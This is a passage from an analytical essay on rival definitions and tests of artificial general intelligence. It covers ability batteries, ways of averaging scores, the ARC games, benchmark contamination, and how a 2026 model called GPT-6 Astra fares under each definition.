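| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
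| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback alone | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
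| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading an instruction | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. It also lost points for making up facts. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and a good answer is that he never fought there. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition gives scores only for these two models, and none for newer ones.

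A system must score 100 percent to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best questions available at the time. This keeps the definition usable after developers have trained their systems on the old questions. But Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two testers may give the same system different scores. A score from 2025 also may not be comparable with one from 2028.

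The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every tested ability. Rhythm and musical judgment are worth one point each, so a professor with no ear for music might score 98. A blind professor would lose most of the points for visual processing, though few people would doubt that she was generally intelligent. A score below 100 therefore can't show by itself that a mind lacks general intelligence. A lower pass mark would solve this problem, but then the result would depend on how testers combine the ten scores.

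### How one missing ability affects the score

Suppose a system scores 100 percent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is (9 × 100 + 0)/10 = 90 percent. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0. A system that scored 90 percent on every ability would get 90 percent by either method.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of ten ability scores, but warn that it could mislead. A system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage, which would give it a kind of amnesia. The researchers recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the overall score.

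Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should change, because strength in one ability doesn't make up for the lack of another. He uses a family of averages,

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest single score as *p* falls without limit. In the table below, nine abilities are at 100 percent and only the tenth varies. The harmonic mean counts as zero when any score is zero.

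| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79.4 | 52.6 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 50 |

The geometric mean jumps from 0 to 63 when the tenth score rises from 0 to 1, though a real test could hardly detect that one-point difference. Fourati avoids the collapse to zero by replacing any score of zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. That figure depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of a millionth, since a thousandth would have given about 31.

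Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent. In its favor, he points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult puzzles, were between about 10 and 18 percent, closer to 24 percent than to the arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence, because a score on a puzzle test depends on how hard the puzzles are.

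The choice of average doesn't affect which systems score 100 percent, since all these averages reach 100 only when every score does. It matters to anyone who sets a lower pass mark, or who thinks that a score of 57 percent puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30 percent of full marks, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points. Its geometric mean, without Fourati's adjustment, would rise from 0 to about 54, but neither mean measures how much work is left.

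### Whether workarounds count

Engineers can work around GPT-5's missing memory by putting everything it needs to know into a very long prompt, or by letting it search a database of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. Long prompts take a lot of computation and don't work well for tasks that build up weeks of context, and searching for facts doesn't replace learning from experience.

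Critics reply that ruling out workarounds could deny the label to machines that everyone would recognize as AGI. A household assistant might write everything down, consult its notes instantly, and after ten years still remember each child's allergies and every mistake it has made. If notes don't count as memory, it would get no points for memory storage and wouldn't be AGI, whatever else it could do. Critics also find the rule inconsistent, because testers allow a language model to write out its reasoning step by step, which uses its skill at writing to make up for weak reasoning. They add that an AGI might consist of several programs that are intelligent only when connected, and a tester who disconnected them would miss the intelligence.

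If the critics are right, a system that scores 100 percent may be AGI, but so may some that score lower. Hendrycks and colleagues had good reason to distrust the workarounds of 2025, but a tester can find out whether a workaround is bad without banning it. For example, she could teach the household assistant a new procedure and have the assistant carry it out three weeks later. If it does so as well as a person would, its use of notes seems a poor reason to disqualify it.

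Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, test the whole system, including its built-in tools. One reason is that companies often don't disclose a system's parts, which may not be separable anyway. They admit that this causes problems. For example, a system that looks up the date of a battle online has shown that it can search, not that it can remember. They say the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

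### DeepMind's levels and profiles

Burnell and colleagues wrote their proposal at Google DeepMind as a successor to the company's levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Position*. The entry level only requires a system to equal an unskilled human. The higher levels depend on what share of skilled adults a system can match. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, "competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

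This tells a tester how well a system must do, but not exactly what it must do. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence* points out that Morris and colleagues don't specify the range of tasks. Without a specified range, people can't agree on whether a particular failure disqualifies a system from a level.

The comparison group can also change. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean "competent AGI", but describes that as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human can't read Japanese, so a machine that can't either would match the median human at translating it, but would be far below the median professional translator.

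Burnell and colleagues are more specific about both. They list ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They would measure speed separately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score. They say the tasks should be kept private and independently checked, and the comparison group should be a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. For each faculty, the tester would calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms.

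Burnell and colleagues offer a necessary condition for AGI but no sufficient one, so there is no pass mark. They say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. But they would want further scrutiny even of a system in the 99th percentile for all ten faculties.

The necessary condition is too strict if "lags behind" means scoring below the human median. About half of the sample is below the median in any one faculty, so if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share is larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but most people would still have at least one score below the median and so fail to match the generality of human intelligence under this rule. It would be fairer to ask whether a system's weaknesses are worse than those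 people usually have.

The profiles in the paper are invented examples, because good tests for several of the faculties don't exist yet. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build these tests.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet thinks lists of skills measure the wrong thing, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. By this definition, if two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, the first is more intelligent. Chen and colleagues used a similar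 pair of chess players to argue that learning time doesn't matter.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a position between the two. The speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. If so, slow learning is evidence against a system's intelligence but doesn't disprove it.

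Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests based on his idea. The tests are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People needed about 30 seconds for an average task in the first version and 300 in the second. The third version consists of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win.

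The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games measure efficiency by counting actions. A system beats the benchmark if it uses no more actions than people do, on average, in private games it has not seen before. *Schema* (2026) describes the scoring. Later levels count for more, and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions as people on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. The best systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026, though newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra have done far better.

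The score counts only actions, so a system can use any amount of computing power between moves, which Bach would object to. The score also doesn't show how many similar games a system practiced during training, although this practice matters under Chollet's definition. And success at small games wouldn't show that a system could learn *any* human skill, such as nursing or contract law. A system that learns the games much less efficiently than people do isn't AGI by the foundation's definition, but one that matches people may not be AGI either.

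### A job that the judge chooses

The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks the public expects AGI to be able to do most or all office work, so in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) he proposes the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work that can be done with a computer, an internet connection and ordinary software. The test-taker is either a machine or a skilled professional, and neither is told in advance what the work will be. For example, the judge might train the test-taker as a call center operator, have them take calls, and give feedback as they go. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

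This is close to what an employer would want to know. But a machine that could take calls might be hopeless at bookkeeping, and Ng doesn't specify how many jobs it has to do. By the calculation in the previous section, 59 randomly chosen jobs without a failure would support a success rate above 95 percent. At three days each, that is 177 days of work for the machine, and a skilled professional also has to do each job for comparison. No single person could match the specialists at all 59 jobs.

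In late 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, instead agreed on a fixed list of ten tasks for a bet. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Some are things that many people can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Three call for books, screenplays or scientific discoveries good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and a system would have to do at least one of these three to reach eight. The list is fine for a bet because both men accepted it beforehand, but as a definition of AGI it would require a machine to do something that hardly any human can.

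### Training on the test

A child who correctly spells 20 words chosen by her teacher can probably spell many others. But if she memorized those words in advance, her score is weak evidence that she can spell other words. Tests of AI systems have the same problem, because developers may have trained a system on the test questions or very similar ones. They may do this by accident, since published questions spread across the internet.

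The ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of this in Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The model receives the puzzles as grids of numbers that stand for colors. The prompt didn't mention the ARC puzzles or explain which number stood for which color, but the model's written reasoning used the right colors. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. This seems right, though the evidence doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles used for the official score.

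It may not have needed to. The foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers, and learn from the successful solutions. After millions of such puzzles, few of the private ones would be unfamiliar to the model. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions of its test, perhaps unintentionally.

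Whether such practice is cheating depends on what the test is supposed to measure. A system that has practiced on a million algebra problems and can now solve new ones can do algebra, so it should get the points for mathematics under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. But Chollet wants to measure how well a system copes with a kind of problem it has hardly seen before, and the test can't measure that if the system has practiced on a million similar puzzles.

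One remedy is to rephrase the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, since a system that has only memorized answers should then do worse. Another is to keep the questions secret. According to *Schema*, ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 that the foundation holds back. The foundation now thinks that secrecy isn't enough, and that private tasks should also differ in kind from the public examples. Ng's proposal goes furthest, because it has no fixed set of questions to train on.

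### When a new test is fair

People who deny that a system is AGI often propose a new test after the system passes the old one, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair only if passing the old test was supposed to be sufficient for AGI. Someone who said only that an AGI must be able to solve ARC puzzles can consistently deny that a machine that solves them is AGI, but someone who said that solving them would be enough has to accept the result or explain what was wrong with the test.

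There may be a good reason to replace a test. Ng recalls that machines in the Loebner Prize chatbot contest needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. Typing errors have little to do with intelligence, so it was reasonable to look for a better test. The ARC Prize Foundation had evidence that developers had trained on puzzles like its own, and its testing showed that people could solve every new game. In both cases, the critics could explain how a machine might pass without the ability the test was meant to measure. Others could check this explanation by changing the test and seeing whether the machine's score fell.

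A replacement test is much harder to defend if the only objection to the old one is that a machine passed it. It is also hard to defend if ordinary people would fail it.

Even a series of fair tests can make it impossible to refute the claim that a system isn't AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between current AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test as AI improves. The series has no overall pass mark, although each version has a clear one. If a system passed the third version, the foundation could look for other tasks that people find easy and the system finds hard. Finding one would be good evidence that the system still couldn't do everything that people can. But if the foundation found none, a skeptic could still say that such a task exists and nobody has thought of it yet. Like the claim that there are white ravens, the skeptic's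 claim could be verified by finding an example, but no failed search could refute it.

A skeptic could avoid this by agreeing in advance when to stop looking. For example, test designers might have one year to find a task that nine out of ten adults can learn in an afternoon and the system can't. If they failed, the skeptic would have to concede. The designers might still have missed such a task, but the skeptic would have made a claim that could turn out to be wrong. People who announce that AGI has arrived should also commit to a test in advance. Ng complains that businesses predicting AGI within a few quarters usually set a much lower bar than the public has in mind.

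## GPT-6 Astra judged by rival definitions

The two best-known announcements of AGI in 2026 came in September. On September 3, the day GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had already proposed.

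### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman closed his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was more careful earlier in the briefing, when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and called AGI "a much more gray, fuzzy thing," the studio blog StudioMeyer reports. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted.

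In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said he expected AI to cross "most people's AGI threshold" at about this time, adding, "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". Taken literally, this is a forecast about what people will call AGI, which a poll could check. But like the Gallup poll that Turing rejected, such a poll would show only how people use the term.

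Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year, when he said he was "70 to 80% there". According to R&D World, he expected AI to still be jagged within a couple of years but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. That could become a testable definition if somebody listed the tasks.

Huang had already claimed in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Fridman asked whether an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion within five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. He pointed out that Fridman had not said the company had to stay that valuable, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

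Fridman's criterion is a poor guide to general intelligence. If ordinary people are generally intelligent, building a billion-dollar company can't be a necessary condition, because hardly anyone has done it. It isn't sufficient either, since a program might do it with one lucky app. Huang did not mention this criterion in September, and Astra had not met it. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Gil Luria as saying "it's a hypothetical" until somebody builds such a business with an AI model.

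The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more of the chips used to train AI along with his announcement. That incentive is a good reason to look for evidence from someone else, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

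### The games that Astra won

The best such evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of small computer games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores on the foundation's unpublished games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. Both scores are for the same model, but each was achieved with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

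During a game, the harness sends the model a long series of requests. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, which is like repeatedly losing your train of thought and having to pick it up again from a notepad. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

The adapter affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on the effort setting, but with the adapter it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting.

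The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so its scores are the right ones for comparing models. OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9 percent next to 7.8 percent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and many news reports repeated the comparison. But Sol got its score on the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that same harness.

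The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. If that is a necessary condition, Astra doesn't meet it. But it is hard to see why an AGI should have to play without this kind of memory when every human player had it.

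The human scores come from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for puzzle skill. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Excluding players who got stuck makes the baseline a little stricter than a median of all players would be. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer per level on average.

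Astra therefore learned these games with less trial and error than a typical successful human player, but at a higher cost. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817. Even if it covered all 110 games the foundation holds back, it cost about $171 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It later called the result meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. The foundation had never treated success at them as sufficient for AGI, so it was not changing its standard. Its plans for the next test are more questionable. It is considering how to test for open-ended innovation and for recursive self-improvement,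 in which an AI builds better versions of itself. Most people can do little of the first and none of the second, so a machine could fail both tests and still be as intelligent as a person.

### Scores with no human beside them

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists about 40 results, including these:

| Test | OpenAI's category | Astra | Best other model in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Academic | 96.0 | 95.3 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
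| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 97.6 | 87.8 (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic | 57.2 | 65.0 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 72.6 | 70.2 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3 | 55.5 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9 | 55.8 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4 | 31.4 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

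OpenAI compares Astra with five other AI models but gives no human score for any test on its list, including these seven. The list also includes all three versions of the ARC test, which the foundation itself gave to people. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, higher than the other models, but without a human score readers can't tell whether an experienced office worker would have scored 20 percent or 90.

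The missing human score matters less for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Most people could not solve any of them, so Astra outperforms most people at this kind of mathematics. Astra has also contributed to research on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186. These results are impressive, but an AGI must also perform well outside mathematics.

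Astra doesn't beat the other machines on every test either. It trails three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but by OpenAI's own table, whether Astra is the most intelligent depends on how much weight each test gets.

### What several systems can do between them

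A few days after the release, OpenAI announced that it had a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI credited the proposed proof to an internal model more capable than Astra and used Astra to formalize and verify it. The announcement was therefore not further evidence that Astra was AGI. When the Society wrote, on September 10, other mathematicians still had to check the proof.

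The Society's general point is that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. One system may drive a car, another may predict the structure of proteins and a third may write a contract, but it doesn't follow that any of them can do all three. So a list of everything AI can do doesn't describe an AGI.

One reply is that a system that can call on the others should count as one system with them. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal, would test a system together with its built-in tools, and Agüera y Arcas argues that language models can fill their gaps by using other programs. But then the tester has to test the combined system, and the version of Astra that OpenAI released did not include the internal model. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code, and Astra built a maze solver and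 other tools. ARC Prize described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and noted that its human players had no such help.

The Society's own table shows that little of the evidence is about Astra. For at least two of the proposed tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the entry is "Prior GPT evidence", which means results from earlier models. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by its design. A newer model won't necessarily do as well as earlier ones. Astra might do worse at Turing's game than GPT-4.5 did, because a machine can lose that game by being too capable.

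### The verdict under each definition

The table below applies the main definitions and tests to Astra. "Not tested" means neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published a result for Astra on such a test.

| Definition or test | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: open-ended competence through language | Yes | He thinks the first language models already had it |
| Chen and colleagues: almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | Yes | They thought weaker models qualified |
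| Google DeepMind's "emerging AGI" | Yes | ChatGPT had reached this level by 2023 |
| Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" | Not tested | It requires a comparison with skilled adults over a wide range of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not tested | Nobody has compared Astra with workers across the economy |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks for ten abilities | Not tested | GPT-5 scored 57 percent |
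| Burnell and colleagues: no faculty below the human level | Not tested | Good tests for several faculties did not exist in March |
| Metaculus's two lists of criteria | Not tested | They include a Turing test and, for the harder question, a robot |
| Ng: a job of the judge's choice | Not tested | A judge has to design several days of work |
| The "coffee test": making coffee in a stranger's home | Not tested | It requires a body |
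| ARC Prize: acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not established | The games cover one kind of skill |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not so far | Nobody has shown Astra doing eight of them |
| Bach: learning much from little data and computing power | No | OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips |
| The 2023 contract: about $100 billion in profits | No | OpenAI doesn't expect to break even until 2030, as Kahn reports |
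| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | No verdict | Nobody can calculate the score, and there is no threshold |
| Majumdar: performance on a stated distribution of tasks | No verdict | Brockman and Huang did not state one |

Few definitions besides Bach's standard and the contract's clearly rule out Astra as AGI. For most, the answer is unknown because nobody has done the testing. Astra meets three definitions, but earlier, weaker models had already met them. If one of those three is right, AGI arrived years before Astra, and Brockman and Huang got the date wrong.

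The consulting firm Forrester counts Astra as the first AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the firm explains that it had predicted a first stage, "competent AGI", between 2026 and 2030, in which a system works on related tasks over several days, notices gaps in its own knowledge, and acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Forrester deserves credit for writing down these conditions in advance. But other people call a system that is competent only within a specific domain narrow AI, so Forrester's definition omits the breadth that the word "general" was meant to add.

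OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Brockman left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Without answers to her questions, two readers could disagree about whether Astra is AGI and neither would be wrong.

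Astra would probably fail Hendrycks and colleagues' definition if someone tested it, because they don't accept workarounds for a missing memory. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra keeps notes and searches its earlier work when a task outgrows the text it can consider at once. When the Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, Brockman replied that whether a system remembers by changing itself or by writing on a "scratchpad" is a detail, as long as it adapts to what people need. He and Hendrycks's group could therefore agree on what Astra can recall but disagree on whether its notes and searches count as memory.

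### The objections and how strong they are

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that a child of eight can. A single trivial task that such a child can do and Astra cannot would prove him right, though Walsh did not name one. Such a task would also refute the claim that Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities, but it would not refute Chen and colleagues, who require only *almost* all of them.

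Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. The foundation agrees with the first point. The second does not rule out a battery of tests, such as those psychologists use for people.

Johnson argues that there is no stable definition or measurement to judge Astra by, so she does not accept that it is AGI. If she is right, nobody can show that Astra *isn't* AGI either, so her argument supports withholding judgment.

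Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is an odd complaint about a machine that is supposed to match people, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can would be a strong candidate for AGI. But he didn't say how much of what he can do Astra can do too. The result on prime numbers is some evidence against him on creativity, although Astra only "helped" with it, and that description comes from OpenAI.

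Marcus was more impressed than usual. In a post quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he accepted that Astra appeared to be a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize had found Astra writing down the objects and rules of each game in a compact code it had invented. But he wanted to see more, and in his reply to Huang he pointed to the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage.

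The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of that list "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". He had asked GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. The Society's warning applies to failures as well as successes, so GPT-5.6's trouble doesn't show that Astra would have the same trouble.

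Halperin also suggests looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise them by about a point. If machines could do most paid work better than people, growth would presumably be very fast, and investors who saw this coming would push rates up. Astra's release hardly affected real rates. Halperin cites a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term interest rates on US government debt have on average *fallen* slightly around major model releases. This is modest evidence that Astra is not AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, since investors may be wrong, and a machine could be capable of most jobs for years before employers let it do them. It is hardly evidence about whether Astra meets definitions based on cognitive abilities, because a machine might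 match an educated adult and still cost too much to change the economy.

### Whether Astra outperforms people on every test

Most of these disagreements would not matter if Astra did at least as well as people on every test and better on some, but the published results do not show this. Even on ARC-AGI-3, if each level counts as a separate test, Astra failed to beat the human baseline on 4 percent of the levels. OpenAI published no human scores with its other results, so those results can't show that Astra is ahead of people, although nobody doubts that it is in some fields, such as mathematics. Many proposed tests were never given to Astra, including the full batteries proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues.

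Some proposed tests, such as making coffee, need a body. Leaving them out would mean choosing a definition, which the appeal to "every test" was supposed to avoid.

The results don't show that people are still ahead on purely cognitive tests either. Walsh expected to find a simple task that Astra fails but had not named one, and Halperin's example involved an older model. Researchers could learn much more by giving Astra and a representative group of adults the same broad set of cognitive tests under the same conditions. OpenAI's list of results includes no such comparison.
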